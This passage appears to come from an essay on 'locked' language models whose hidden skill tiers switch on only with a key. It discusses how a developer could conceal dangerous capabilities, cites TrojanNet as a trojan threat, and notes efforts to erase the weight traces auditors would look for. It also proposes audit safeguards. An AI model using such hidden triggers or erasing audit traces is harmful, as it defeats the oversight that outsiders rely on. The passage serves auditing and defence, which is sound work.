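Outsiders cannot test a skill they cannot switch on, so they have to trust the developer's description of it. A dishonest developer could say a private tier contains Spanish when it contains something dangerous, or not mention the tier at all. Guo and colleagues presented TrojanNet as a threat for this reason. An auditor could search for a hidden arrangement of the weights, but finding none would not show that the model had no hidden skills.

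El Feghali and colleagues reply that their goal is legitimate access, not covert distribution. The distinction between developers is fair, but it does not help someone who has only the file. If locked models became common, hidden tiers might attract less suspicion. El Feghali and colleagues also hope to remove the statistical traces in the weights that an auditor would want to use to look for an undeclared tier.

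A TLM puts a part that outsiders cannot test on the computer of everyone who downloads the model. Outsiders cannot test a withheld module either, but only the developer and its approved users have it.

An independent auditor of a TLM would need the key, a description of the private training data, and tests suited to the private skill. They should work on the developer's computers, so that the audit does not create another copy of the key that could leak. They would also have to confirm that the weights they tested are the ones the developer published. The developer could publish a hash (a short code that changes if the key does) of every key it issues. This would make it harder for the developer to show auditors one key and give users another.

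Even then, the auditor would know only about the keys the developer had disclosed. To rule out others, the auditor would need reliable records of how the developer trained the model. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training" methods for checking such records, but the auditor would need a method that could detect a second configuration trained alongside the first.
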